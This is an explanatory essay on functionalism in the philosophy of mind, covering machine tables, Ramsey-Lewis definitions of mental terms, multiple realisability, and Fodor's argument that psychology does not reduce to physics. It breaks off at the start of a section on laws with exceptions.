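# Functionalism in the Philosophy of Mind: Multiple Realisability, the Standard Objections and the Replies

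## What does functionalism say a mental state is?

Functionalism is a theory of what mental states are. Functionalists hold that what makes a state a pain, a belief or a desire is what the state does: what typically brings it about, what it typically brings about in turn, and how it connects with the creature's other mental states. What the state consists of does not matter. Someone in pain has usually suffered an injury, worries about it, wants the feeling to stop, and winces. Philosophers call such a pattern of causes, effects and links to other mental states a *functional role*, and they call the physical state that plays the role in a particular creature or machine its *realiser*. In humans the realiser of pain might be the firing of certain nerve fibres. (The literature's stock example is "C-fibre stimulation", a stand-in for whatever neuroscientists eventually find.)

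Many ordinary kinds are also defined by what they do. Anything that mixes fuel with air for an internal combustion engine is a carburettor, whatever its shape or metal. The philosopher Ned Block adds the kidney in *What is functionalism?* (1996), since scientists define it by its role in filtering the blood. A forerunner of the idea appears in Aristotle, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), identified the soul with the powers that let a body live, perceive and reason. The modern form dates from the 1960s. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor reached it by comparing minds with computing machines, while David Lewis and the Australian philosopher David Armstrong reached it by asking what words such as "pain" mean. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no theory of mental states has wider support today than functionalism in its various versions.

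### Behaviourism and the identity theory

Functionalists were trying to improve on two earlier theories. Logical behaviourists, among them the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, held that a statement about someone's mind is a statement about how that person is disposed to behave. On this view, "Henry has a toothache" means roughly that Henry will tend to moan and rub his jaw. The theory is attractive because behaviour is public, so a behaviourist can explain how people learn mental words and apply them to one another without appealing to a hidden inner realm.

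Behaviourism faces the problem that no single mental state fixes what a person will do. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Gene believes that rain is coming but leaves the umbrella at home because Gene enjoys singing in the rain. Similarly, Block (2007) notes in *What Is Functionalism?* that people who want an ice-cream cone will reach for one only if they know what it is (and do not take it for a tube of axle grease), and only if they do not care more about losing weight. A behaviourist can cover these cases by adding "other things being equal" to the definition, but explaining that phrase requires mentioning beliefs and desires, which the definition had to avoid.

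In 1963 Putnam added a more extravagant case. He described a community of perfect actors who feel pain but have the settled dispositions of people who feel none, and a community of perfect pretenders who have all the dispositions of people in pain but feel none. If both communities are possible, a disposition to pain behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for pain. A stubborn behaviourist could deny that they are possible, but the example of Gene and the umbrella is harder to reject.

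The rival theory located mental states inside the head. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), U. T. Place accepted a behaviourist account of believing and wanting but thought that pains, after-images and the way things look called for an inner process. He proposed that this process is a brain process, as a scientific hypothesis like "lightning is a motion of electric charges". The "is" in such a sentence tells us what something consists of, as in "his table is an old packing case", rather than what a word means. Correlation alone would not justify the hypothesis, since the tides vary with the moon and nobody concludes that the tides are the moon. The claim about lightning is justified because moving charges explain what people see when they report a flash, and Place expected brain processes to explain what people report about their experiences in the same way.

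J. J. C. Smart (1959), in *Sensations and brain processes*, argued that sensations are strictly identical with brain processes, mainly on grounds of parsimony. If sensations merely accompanied brain processes, science would need extra laws linking configurations of billions of neurons to each sensation, and those laws would be unlike any others in science. The objection that worried Smart most concerned properties. Even if a yellowish-orange after-image is a brain process, people who know nothing about brains can pick it out, so it must have some property by which they do so, and that property seems mental. Smart replied that a report of the after-image amounts to something like "there is something going on which is like what is going on when" I really see an orange. These words are *topic-neutral*, meaning that they leave open whether what is going on is physical. Lewis and Armstrong later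 built on this reply.

The *type identity theory*, which descends from Place and Smart, holds that each kind of mental state is one kind of brain state. Putnam thought this very ambitious, because it requires a single physical state common to every creature that can feel pain, including octopuses.

### Putnam's machine tables

In *The nature of mental states* (1975, first published in 1967), Putnam proposed that pain is "a functional state of a whole organism". He explained the phrase using the machine table, a device from the theory of computation. A machine table lists finitely many states and inputs, and for each pairing of a state with an input it gives an output and the next state. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) illustrates it with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

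| Input | Machine in state S1 | Machine in state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Emit nothing; go to S2 | Emit a Coke; go to S1 |
| Dime | Emit a Coke; stay in S1 | Emit a Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

If the machine is in S1 and receives a nickel, it dispenses nothing and moves to S2. In S2, another nickel produces a Coke and returns the machine to S1, while a dime produces a Coke and five cents in change. Because the same coin can have different results, a correct description of the machine has to mention its internal states and can't just pair each coin with a single response.

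So what is S1? The table supports only this answer. A machine is in S1 if there are two states, P and Q, such that the machine is in P and the following hold:

- in P, a nickel produces nothing and leads to Q, while a dime produces a Coke and leaves the machine in P;
- in Q, a nickel produces a Coke and leads to P, while a dime produces a Coke and a nickel and leads to P.

The definition mentions only coins, Coke and moves between states, so P could be the position of a lever or the charge on a capacitor. Block points out that the machine's parts could even be scattered around the world and communicate by radio. As a crude picture of the theory, Block suggests thinking of S1 as wanting a dime and S2 as wanting a nickel. Functionalists do not believe that a Coke machine wants anything, but they claim that some vastly larger table describes a person, and that the person's mental states are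 states of that table.

To realise a table, a physical object must satisfy the table's conditionals for inputs it never received as well as for those it did, as Block explains. If you shout "one" at a bucket of water twice, you can, with some ingenuity, pair the bucket's successive physical conditions with the successive states of a simple automaton that indicates whether it has received an odd or an even number of ones. But the bucket doesn't realise the automaton's table, because no fact about the bucket settles what it would have done if you had shouted something else.

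Putnam's own machine table, unlike the Coke machine's, is probabilistic. Given a state and a set of sensory inputs, it specifies the probability of each next state and each movement. An organism that can feel pain must have a table that includes something like an ordering of preferences and some capacity to learn from experience. It is in pain when its inputs fall in a certain subset, roughly the signals of bodily damage to which its preferences assign a strongly negative value. Putnam also required that no part of the organism have a table of that kind on its own, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single organism in pain. The proposal is compatible with an immaterial soul, since a system made up of a body and a soul could satisfy a machine table.

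Few functionalists now identify mental states with machine-table states. A machine is in exactly one such state at a time, but a person can be thirsty, in pain and worried about money all at once, and each of these states has its own causes and effects. Functionalists therefore needed a way to define many mental states that a creature can have together.

### Defining pain without mental words

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, supplied one, adapting a technique of the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Lewis introduces it with a detective in a country house who tells the guests that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. X was once the victim's business partner, Y set a time bomb and Z received a lead pipe. The guests have never heard these names before, but they understand them because each name refers to whoever fits the detective's description of its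 bearer. If they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit those descriptions, it follows that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

Lewis treats mental words as names of this sort, and everyday psychology as the story. A deliberately crude theory of pain, close to the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, can serve as an example.

1. Join the generalisations into one sentence. *Bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to cause a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the pain, anxiety, and wincing or moaning.*

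2. Replace each mental term with a variable, using x for pain, y for the belief, z for the desire and w for the anxiety. Leave the words for injury and behaviour alone. *Bodily injury tends to cause x, and x tends to cause y, z, w, and wincing or moaning.*

3. State that there are such states, using the symbol ∃ ("there is"). The result is the theory's *Ramsey sentence*:

   ∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w (bodily injury tends to cause x & x tends to cause y, z and w & x tends to cause wincing or moaning)

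4. Read off the definition by adding that the person is in the state that replaced pain:

   A person is in pain if and only if ∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w (bodily injury tends to cause x & x tends to cause y, z and w & x tends to cause wincing or moaning & the person is in x)

The general recipe is the same for a theory T with any number of mental terms. If pain is the seventeenth of n terms, and i and o stand for the words that describe inputs and outputs, then a person p is in pain if and only if

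∃x₁ … ∃xₙ [T(x₁, …, xₙ; i₁, …, iₖ; o₁, …, oₘ) & p is in x₁₇]

A theory this small cannot define pain adequately. It does not distinguish the belief from the desire, and Block notes that a toy with artificial skin, a brow that wrinkles and a recording of "ouch" could satisfy something very like it. Functionalists need a much richer T, in which belief responds to evidence, desire combines with belief to produce action, and so on for every mental term. Functionalism's bold hypothesis, according to Block, is that the definition given by some such theory captures everything about pain.

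Lewis would assemble T from platitudes about the mind that everyone knows and that everyone knows everyone else knows. Some will be false, so Lewis asks only that most of them hold. The theory must also have a single realisation in a given creature or species. If nothing comes close to fitting the roles, the word "pain" names nothing, like "the moon of Venus"; if two sets of states fit equally well, it is like "the moon of Mars", a phrase that fails because Mars has two moons. (Lewis later preferred, at least in some cases, to treat a doubly filled role as making the word ambiguous.)

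The everyday account of pain mentions desire, the account of desire mentions belief, and the account of belief mentions desire again, so defining each word separately would be circular. The Ramsey–Lewis method avoids this by defining all the mental words together, just as the vending machine's table defines S1 and S2 together. The right-hand side of the definition contains no mental words, only vocabulary for injury, movement, cause and logic, which people can understand before they have any theory of mind. Armstrong made the same point by saying that the concepts of purpose, perception and belief have to be introduced together or not at all.

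Descriptions of behaviour could still make the definitions circular. "She passed the ball to a team-mate" already implies intentions, so a definition of desire that relied on it would presuppose desire. Armstrong therefore required that "behaviour" mean mere bodily movement. Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, worried that this goes too far, since ordinary people don't know the angles of the knee and speeds of the foot, and such descriptions would never fit an alien with a different body. Lewis's compromise was to describe the movement by what it would have achieved in standard conditions, which does not imply that the kicker has a mind. For example, on flat ground, in normal gravity and with a ball in place, the motion would have sent the ball to a player standing in a particular spot.

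Like behaviourism, the resulting theory ties mental words to stimulus and response, but the two disagree about whether mental states are inner causes of behaviour. Ryle denied that a disposition is a state that causes anything. A Ramsey sentence begins with "there is a state", so anyone who accepts it accepts that there are inner states that injury causes and that cause wincing. Because the definition concerns *typical* causes and effects, *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (Lewis 1966) could allow for a perfect actor who shows pain without having it and a total paralytic who has it without showing it.

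A drawback of this account is that the mental words either all refer to something or none do. If everyday psychology turned out to be badly wrong, the account implies that there would be no pains, beliefs or desires.

### Common sense or science?

The recipe works for any theory T, and functionalists disagree about which T to use. *Analytic functionalists*, such as Lewis and Armstrong, take it from common sense, or *folk psychology*, the everyday explanation of behaviour by beliefs, desires and feelings. They think the resulting definitions give the meanings of mental words, so they can use only what ordinary speakers know, at least implicitly, and must describe inputs and outputs in terms that anyone could observe. This view of meaning gives them an answer to the objection that troubled Smart. If "pain" means "the state with such-and-such causes and effects", then people can pick out a brain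 state by that description without knowing that it is a brain state, and without relying on any irreducibly mental property. However, a definition built from common-sense platitudes may be too coarse to tell similar mental states apart, or may fit things that have no mind.

*Psychofunctionalists*, Fodor among them, take T from the best scientific psychology. Fodor's example is the decay of a memory trace, a process that psychologists posit to explain forgetting. Any process that does that job in a creature is trace decay, whichever molecules carry it out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychofunctionalists can use experiments to separate depression from sadness, even where ordinary observation does not distinguish them, and can drop a state such as buyer's regret if the evidence does not support it. They may also specify inputs and outputs as signals in particular neurons.

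Psychofunctionalists face different risks. Their definitions are hypotheses that further research may overturn, and a creature whose psychology matched ours in outline but differed in detail would not share our mental states. Some psychofunctionalists willingly accept that consequence. A worse possibility is that mature psychology will differ so much from folk psychology that its definitions will no longer be definitions of belief and pain. Analytic functionalists avoid this problem, but only because their definitions stay close to what people already think.

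### The role or its occupant?

A separate disagreement concerns which thing the word "pain" picks out once the definition is in place. Lewis compares pain with the state of being unlocked in a cylindrical combination lock for a bicycle chain. To be unlocked is to be in the state that setting the right combination typically causes, and that typically causes the lock to open at a gentle pull. Open up the lock and you find a row of slotted discs, and it is the alignment of the slots that has those causes and effects. So for locks of this kind, being unlocked *is* the alignment of the slots. The argument about the mind has the same form:

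- Pain = the state that plays the pain role (from the meaning of "pain").
- C-fibre stimulation = the state that plays the pain role (from physiology).
- Therefore pain = C-fibre stimulation.

Lewis therefore took functionalism to support the identity theory, while Putnam and Fodor took it to refute that theory, even though both sides start from much the same definitions.

Functionalists disagree about what pain is. A *realiser functionalist*, such as Lewis, holds that pain is whatever physical state plays the pain role in a given kind of creature. A *role functionalist* holds that pain is the higher-level property of having some state or other that plays that role. Block explains the difference with a lottery. The winning number may be 17 in one draw and 596 in another. "The winning number is 17" is then true of the first draw, but it leaves out what 17 and 596 have in common, which is that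 each of them won.

Role functionalists can say that a human and an octopus in pain are in the same mental state, which was much of the reason for adopting functionalism. But they have to explain how a higher-level property can cause anything when the nerve fibres seem to cause all of pain's effects. Realiser functionalists avoid this problem because they identify pain with whatever causes those effects. They must accept, though, that if octopus nerves differ enough from ours, "pain" names one state in us and another in the octopus.

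Block objects that an identity restricted to one species does not answer the main question, which is what makes all these states pains, and that Lewis can answer it only by citing their role. Lewis had already conceded this. In 1966 he distinguished an experience, the state that occupies the role, from the attribute of *having* the experience, which is the attribute of being in whatever state occupies the role. He told Block that having pain is a functional property, common to every creature in pain. This narrows the dispute to whether the word "pain" refers to the state that occupies the role or to the property of being in such a state.

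Whether a mental state is a functional role or the state that realises it is a separate question from whether common sense or science specifies the role. Lewis combined analytic functionalism with realiser functionalism, but all four combinations are consistent.

### Types, tokens and supervenience

Much of the argument over functionalism depends on whether a claim concerns kinds of mental state, called *types*, or individual occurrences, called *tokens*. In Block's example, the word "teeth" contains five letter tokens but only three letter types, because t and e each occur twice. Similarly, the headache you had this morning was a token of the type headache. The type identity theory is a claim about types. *Token physicalism* is the weaker claim that each individual mental event is some physical event, and it allows that two pains may have nothing physical in common that makes them both pains.

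A role functionalist can therefore reject the type identity theory and still believe that everything is physical. Most functionalists believe this, although Putnam's remark about souls shows that it does not follow from functionalism. Smart (2006) played down the contrast between functionalism and the identity theory because the two camps hardly differ about what exists.

Token physicalism leaves open how mental properties depend on physical ones. This dependence is usually called *supervenience*. Mental properties supervene on physical properties if there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. Lewis illustrates the relation with a picture made of tiny light or dark dots. Two such pictures cannot differ in symmetry or clutter unless their dots differ. The dependence runs only one way, since moving a few dots may leave the picture just as cluttered.

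*Nonreductive physicalists* hold that mental properties depend on physical ones in this way but are not identical with them. Role functionalism fits this position well. The physical facts about a creature, together with the laws of nature, settle whether it has a state that plays the pain role. But having such a state is a different property from having C-fibre stimulation, since another creature could have one without the other. Lewis thought the label "nonreductive" was a mistake. If the dots fix everything about the picture, the picture is nothing over and above the dots, and Lewis counted that as reduction.

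## Why was multiple realisability thought to stop psychology reducing to brain science?

Lewis used the word "reduction" broadly. Philosophers who deny that psychology reduces to brain science usually agree with him that the physical facts fix the mental ones, as the dots fix the picture. They deny the more specific claim that the kinds of state psychologists study line up one for one with the kinds brain scientists study. Their main reason is *multiple realisability*, the claim that one kind of mental state can have physically different realisers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, arguments from this claim are largely responsible for a decades-long consensus that psychology does not reduce. Putnam used the claim against the type identity theory in 1967, and in 1974 Fodor used it to defend every science other than physics against reduction.

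### Putnam's octopus

Putnam's 1967 paper proposing machine tables as a theory of pain first appeared as "Psychological Predicates" and was reprinted as "The Nature of Mental States". Before attacking the identity theory, Putnam rejected the popular objection that pain cannot be a brain state because people can know they are in pain while knowing nothing about their brains. By that reasoning, temperature could not be mean molecular kinetic energy, since people can know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules. Such cases show only that the two concepts differ.

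Putnam, like Place, treated the identity theory as a scientific hypothesis. For it to be true, he argued, there must be some physical-chemical state that the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in whenever the animal is in pain, and that no physically possible creature incapable of pain could be in. Because the theory is about what pain is, not just what accompanies it on Earth, the match must also hold by natural law for any extraterrestrial that can feel pain.

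Putnam conceded that such a state might exist. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cell, and yet their structures are nearly identical. Perhaps evolution converges in the same way on one physical basis for pain all over the universe. Putnam thought this an ambitious hypothesis, and a still more ambitious one given that identity theorists wanted their theory to cover every mental state. If hungry mammals and hungry octopuses are in different physical-chemical states, the general theory is false even if pain has the same basis everywhere. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that researchers could find at least one such case. (An identity theorist could respond by giving up hunger and keeping pain, so a single case would do less damage than Putnam's word "collapsed" suggests. The theory would lose its generality, though, and that was much of its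 appeal.)

Putnam also had a positive reason to prefer functional states. People judge whether an animal is thirsty from its behaviour. Similar behaviour in two animals is some reason to suspect that they have a similar functional organisation, but a much weaker reason to suspect that they are physically alike in detail. An animal would not count as thirsty if it never tried to drink and drinking never satisfied it. So any two animals that count as thirsty will at least seem to share a rough functional organisation, and psychologists can reasonably hope to find some laws that hold across species. Neurophysiologists have less reason to hope for such laws. Putnam admitted that the similarity is partly an artefact of how people identify thirst. This leaves him open to the objection that a coarse enough description will make almost any two animals look psychologically alike.

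The attack on the identity theory and the case for functionalism are separate arguments, and an objection to one may leave the other standing. The first is a short deduction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out roughly like this:

1. Every mental kind can have physically distinct kinds of realiser.
2. If a mental kind can have physically distinct kinds of realiser, it is not identical to any one physical kind.
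3. Therefore no mental kind is identical to any one physical kind.

The argument is valid, so an identity theorist has to reject a premise. The case for functionalism is less conclusive. Functional states seem to be the kind of state that humans and octopuses could share, which makes functionalism a reasonable hypothesis but doesn't rule out others.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam claimed only that pain probably goes along with different physical states in different animals. His passage about octopuses does not mention realisation. This helps the argument, because realisation is a functionalist notion and an identity theorist could fairly object if Putnam had assumed it from the start.

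### Injured brains, convergent evolution and machines

In *What Psychological States are Not* (1972), Block and Fodor gave three reasons to expect that different physical states underlie the same kind of mental state. One came from the psychologist Karl Lashley, who held that a wide range of psychological functions can each be carried out by many different brain structures. Block and Fodor allowed that Lashley may have overstated this, but they thought it clear that the nervous system is highly adaptable. For instance, right-handed people can develop language in the right hemisphere of the brain after an early injury.

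Block and Fodor also appealed to evolution. Unrelated species often evolve similar body shapes or behaviour because they face similar problems, though their physiology may be quite different. Block and Fodor suggested that the same may be true of minds, so a distant species could share much of human psychology without sharing the physiology. Putnam's octopus eye is also a case of convergence, but there the structure converged as well as the function. Whether convergence supports multiple realisability therefore depends on how many physical solutions a given problem allows.

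Their remaining reason concerned artefacts. If it makes sense to ascribe mental states to a machine at all, then for any match between mental states and brain states in an organism, engineers could probably build something psychologically similar without that match.

An identity theorist can accommodate differences between species by retreating, as Lewis did, to a separate identity for each species. Differences between two people, or within one person before and after an injury, are much harder to accommodate this way, because the theorist has to define narrower and narrower kinds. In 1993 the philosopher Terence Horgan went further and suggested that a single person might realise the same belief in radically different ways at one moment, though he stressed that nobody yet knows whether this happens.

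Not every physical difference counts as multiple realisation. No two human brains match molecule for molecule, and nobody thinks that refutes the identity theory. According to Polger and Shapiro in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, variation counts as multiple realisation only if it is incompatible with brain-based theories of the mind and favours functionalism or something like it.

A reductionist could say that pain is the state of having C-fibres firing *or* being in octopus state O *or* being in Martian state M, and so on. Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc and not worth taking seriously. Block and Fodor argued against it at more length. They doubted that each mental state has its own list of physical states, since almost any physical state could probably realise almost any mental state in some system. Even if there were such a list, it might match the mental state only by accident.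 They cited the philosopher Donald Davidson's remark that even if someone found a physical description true of all and only the creatures in a given mental state, nothing could reasonably persuade us that they had found it.

Block and Fodor's last objection is that listing the physical states that realise each mental state can lead to a contradiction. Suppose that physical state O realises pain in one creature and hunger in another, so that O appears on both the pain list and the hunger list. Being in any state on a list is enough for the corresponding mental state, so every creature in O would be both in pain and hungry, which contradicts the supposition. Adding the time and place to each entry removes the contradiction, but a list of dated, located events is no longer anything like a law. An identity theorist who follows Lewis could add the kind of creature instead, which would still leave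 something lawlike within each kind. The objection is therefore much stronger against a single list for all creatures than against a separate identity for each species.

Block and Fodor concluded that the identity theory sorts mental states too finely by their physical make-up, and that Putnam's machine tables sort them too finely by their effects. A machine-table state is defined by all of its outputs and all of its successors, so if you are most likely to say "damn" when you stub your toe and I am most likely to say "darn", our pains are states of different kinds. Any state that leads to one of these pains must then also differ in kind from its counterpart in the other person.

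### Do the creatures have to exist?

Some defenders of multiple realisability appeal to evidence and others to what they can conceive. The empirical version is that one kind of mental state has physically different realisers in creatures that exist or that the laws of nature permit. The conceptual version is only that such creatures are possible in the widest sense.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the conceptual version of the argument with two people, Alexander and Madeleine. Alexander's pains occur with the firing of C-fibres, and Madeleine's occur with the firing of different fibres, called "q-fibres". If pain were identical to C-fibre firing, neither could occur without the other, just as nothing could have a mass of one kilogram without having a mass of 2.2 pounds. So if a person like Madeleine is even possible, pain is not C-fibre firing, whether or not such a person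 exists.

This argument draws a strong conclusion from very little evidence, and it depends on Madeleine being possible. Its defenders have to infer that she is possible from the fact that we can coherently imagine her, and Putnam's stove is a reason to hesitate over that inference. People can imagine a hot gas whose molecules are barely moving, but there couldn't be one if the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. An identity theorist can likewise say that anyone who seems to imagine Madeleine in pain is really imagining someone who lacks pain and behaves as if she had it.

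The empirical version avoids that step, but its defenders need evidence for the premise. Todorović and Bregant (2025), in *Sacrificing Natural Kinds*, complain that Putnam never produced two creatures in the same mental state but different neural states, and only judged it unlikely that all creatures in the same mental state would share a neural state. The complaint is fair, but Putnam was open about this. He promised to argue "not on a priori grounds" but by showing that a rival hypothesis was more plausible, and Block and Fodor likewise wrote that the decisive arguments against the identity theory were empirical. There is now a separate dispute about what neuroscientists have since learned about real brains.

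The empirical version of the argument can succeed without an actual specimen. Identity theorists held that pain and its brain state go together by natural law, so a machine that would feel pain without neurons is a counterexample if the laws of nature allow it, even if nobody ever builds it. Putnam's extraterrestrials and Block and Fodor's artefacts are both cases of this kind. The evidence for them is indirect, but it concerns what nature allows rather than what people can imagine.

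### What reducing a science involves

Someone might accept all of this and still expect psychology to reduce to brain science, as the theory of heat reduced to mechanics. To explain why it would not, Fodor needed an account of reduction, and the best-developed one at the time was that of the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel.

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel treats reduction as a kind of explanation, in which scientists explain the laws of one theory by means of another, usually one first devised for a different subject. Galileo's laws of falling bodies reduce easily to Newton's mechanics because both concern motion and use much the same concepts. Reduction is more puzzling when the laws of the reduced science contain a term that the reducing science lacks.

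Nagel's example is the Boyle–Charles law for an ideal gas. In modern notation the law is pV = NkT, where p is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature and k a constant. "Temperature" is not a term of mechanics. But if a gas is a vast number of tiny elastic spheres that collide with one another and with the walls of the container, Newton's laws and a statistical assumption about the spheres' positions and momenta imply that pV = ⅔NE, where E is the average kinetic energy of a molecule. This equation contains E where the gas law contains T, so physicists add the postulate kT = ⅔E, and the gas law follows by substitution.

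Nagel held that to reduce one science to another, scientists must connect each distinctive term of the reduced science with terms of the reducing science, and must then be able to derive the reduced science's laws from those of the reducing science. Later philosophers named these connecting statements *bridge laws*.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, put the model into symbols. A *special science* is any science other than basic physics, such as geology, economics or psychology. Let S₁ and S₂ be two kinds that such a science deals with, and P₁ and P₂ two kinds from physics:

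- (1) S₁x → S₂x, a law of the special science
- (2a) S₁x ⇄ P₁x, a bridge law
- (2b) S₂x ⇄ P₂x, a bridge law
- (3) P₁x → P₂x, a law of physics

The single arrow means "brings about", and the double arrow marks a link that holds in both directions. Here S₁ is pain and S₂ is the desire for relief. Anyone in pain is in physical state P₁ (2a), P₁ brings about P₂ (3), and anyone in P₂ desires relief (2b). So law (1), that pain brings about a desire for relief, follows from physics and the bridge laws. The reduction can also go in stages, from psychology to neurology, from neurology to biochemistry and so on down, as long as every link holds. A special science reduces to physics when scientists can derive all its laws in this way.

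Fodor admitted that this is a stronger version of reductionism than many philosophers of science held, but suspected that the weaker versions shared its main fault. Robert Richardson objected in 1979 that Nagel's conditions do not require two-way links. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richardson cited passages in which Nagel seems to accept physical conditions that are merely sufficient for the higher-level kind. Such one-way links would let a neuroscientist explain why a particular brain event was a pain. But law (1) is about all pains, and its derivation starts from S₁, so it needs a step from "this creature is in pain" to a physical description. If pain has many realisers, the only safe step is to the entire list of them. Richardson's reading therefore makes reduction easier but doesn't avoid the problem with lists.

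### Every event physical, but no reduction

Fodor then asked what the double arrow means. If (2a) means only that pain and P₁ always occur together, a dualist can accept it, and reduction will not show that pains are physical. So reductionists ought to read (2a) as the claim that every event of something's being in S₁ is identical to an event of its being in P₁, and vice versa. If such identities hold for every event the sciences deal with, token physicalism follows.

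Fodor accepted token physicalism but denied that it implies reduction, since every pain can be a physical event without all pains belonging to one physical kind. He thought that many physiological psychologists had overlooked this. They were committed to finding a neural kind for each mental kind because they thought the alternative was to deny that mental events are physical.

Fodor argued that evidence could support token physicalism even if mental kinds did not match neural kinds one to one. He was answering a possible reductionist objection that, although token physicalism does not entail reduction, such a match may be the only possible evidence for token physicalism. Suppose that every psychological event occurs together with some neurological event, but that psychological events of one kind occur with neurological events of several kinds. Suppose also that neurologists can explain why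 those different neurological events all have whatever effects make something an event of that psychological kind. On Fodor's view, we would then have as good a reason to identify the psychological events with neurological events as we would if each psychological kind matched one neural kind.

Fodor thought scientists had mistaken the point of reduction. He held that its main purpose is to show the physical mechanisms by which events come to obey a higher science's laws, not to find a physical kind to match each kind in that science. Those mechanisms can differ from case to case.

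### Money

The argument depends on what counts as a *natural kind*. Many events consist of something being carried to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no law of nature applies to things because they were carried there. Fodor called a grouping a natural kind, relative to a science, if it appears in that science's laws. He conceded that this explains one unclear notion by another, since people who disagree about kinds will also disagree about laws, and he did not know how to escape the circle.

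If reductionism is true, every grouping that figures in a law of any special science must coincide with a grouping that figures in a law of physics. Fodor did not find this credible. Scientists can often make interesting generalisations about events whose physical descriptions have nothing in common. Whether those descriptions have anything in common often does not affect whether the generalisation is true or how well the evidence supports it. Special sciences largely consist of such generalisations.

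Fodor's example was Gresham's law, usually summarised as "bad money drives out good". If two coins have the same face value but one contains more valuable metal, people hoard that one and spend the other. The law applies to monetary exchanges, each of which is a physical event that obeys the laws of physics. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum (the shell beads of eastern North America), others dollar bills, and others signing a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would therefore be "wildly disjunctive", a long string of unrelated alternatives joined by "or". The chance that the whole string also figures in a law of physics is negligible. If it did, Fodor wrote, that would be "an accident on a cosmic scale".

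Laws support claims about what would happen in cases that have never arisen, so a bridge law for money would also have to cover every system of exchange that the laws of nature permit, including currencies that nobody will ever invent. Fodor imagined an immortal "econophysicist" who waits until the end of history and then writes down a physical description of every exchange that ever took place. If all exchanges are physical events, there must be such a description. But it would only list the exchanges that had happened, so nobody could use it to predict whether some new practice would count as paying.

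Todorović and Bregant dispute Fodor's example, arguing that Gresham's law works only for metal coins, because people profit by melting down the heavier coin and striking it again. In the early 1390s the Duchess of Brabant opened a mint near the territory of a rival, the Count of Flanders, and issued coins that looked almost the same as the Count's but contained slightly less metal. Ordinary people accepted them at par, while experts could collect the Count's coins, recoin them and keep the difference. Nobody can do that with shells or cheques. If Todorović and Bregant are right, Gresham's law has roughly one kind of physical realiser, so it is a poor example for Fodor's argument.

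Fodor had partly insured against this by saying that any true generalisation of any conceivable future economics would do as well. People tend to buy less of something when its price goes up, and they do so whether they pay in coin, by cheque or by card. The case of the two mints still tells against a stronger remark of Fodor's, that the physical descriptions are often "entirely irrelevant" to a generalisation's truth. Whether they are irrelevant has to be checked law by law, and for Gresham's law the metal seems to matter a good deal. (Paul Churchland later rejected the comparison between economics and psychology on different grounds.)

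The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example that the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published in 1984. A pedestrian sees a car crash, runs to a phone booth and dials 9 and then 1. The pedestrian will almost certainly dial another 1 next. Anyone can predict this if they know what the pedestrian saw, know about the emergency number and can guess the intention behind the call. A physiologist who tracked only nerve impulses and finger muscles would have a true account of this one call. But people can learn the number and find out about an emergency in many ways, and they can dial with many different movements, so the physiologist's account would not show what all such calls have in common.

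Fodor expected psychology to resist reduction for the same reasons as economics. Researchers had found only the roughest correspondences between psychological and neurological kinds, and Fodor, like Block, took Lashley's view of the brain seriously. Even a perfect correspondence among living things would not be a law if machines without neurons could share the psychology of organisms, which seemed increasingly likely. The classical picture of unified science was therefore "at the mercy of progress in the field of computer simulation". Fodor took this as a sign that the picture demanded too much, since nobody had meant the unity of science to depend on the programs of Newell, Shaw and Simon, three pioneers of artificial intelligence.

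Fodor said that his reasons for thinking reductionism asks too much were not "knock-down" and couldn't be, because the question is ultimately empirical. Every natural kind could have turned out to match a physical one, just as there could have been a law of hydrodynamics about things carried to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower. However, every mental event could be physical, as token physicalism holds, without each mental kind matching a physical kind. This is a matter of logic, so discoveries about brains cannot change it.

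### Why a list of laws is not a law

Fodor offered a looser model of how the sciences fit together. It keeps the special-science law (1) but replaces each bridge law with a statement of this form, in which ∨ means "or":

(4) Sx ⇄ P₁x ∨ P₂x ∨ … ∨ Pₙx

Each P on the right is a natural kind of physics, but the whole disjunction is not, so statement (4) can be true without being a law. Physical laws apply to each realiser separately. P₁ brings about P₁\*, P₂ brings about P₂\*, and so on, where the starred kinds realise S₂.

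A reductionist can reply that if it is a law that P₁ brings about P₁\*, and a law that P₂ brings about P₂\*, then surely it is also a law that P₁ or P₂ brings about P₁\* or P₂\*. On this view, joining all the cases in this way gives a single physical law that corresponds to (1), so reduction succeeds.

Fodor denied that joining two laws with "or" always produces another law. It is a law that sunlight falling on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat. Together they yield the statement that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat. That statement is true, but it isn't a further law of nature, and "carbohydrate synthesis or heat" isn't a kind of thing that any scientist studies.

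Fodor was relying here on a judgement about what laws are, and he acknowledged that nobody is strictly obliged to share it. But someone who counts the sunlight-or-friction statement as a law can no longer say that natural kinds are the groupings that figure in laws, and Fodor did not know what other account of natural kinds they could give. Either way, his looser model does not require the kinds of the two sciences to match. The more serious response came later from Jaegwon Kim, who argued that if the disjunction of pain's physical realisers is unfit to be a kind, then pain, which coincides with it, is unfit too.

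### Laws with exceptions

Fodor claimed two advantages for the looser model. One is that it explains how the laws of a special science can have exceptions when the laws of physics have none.

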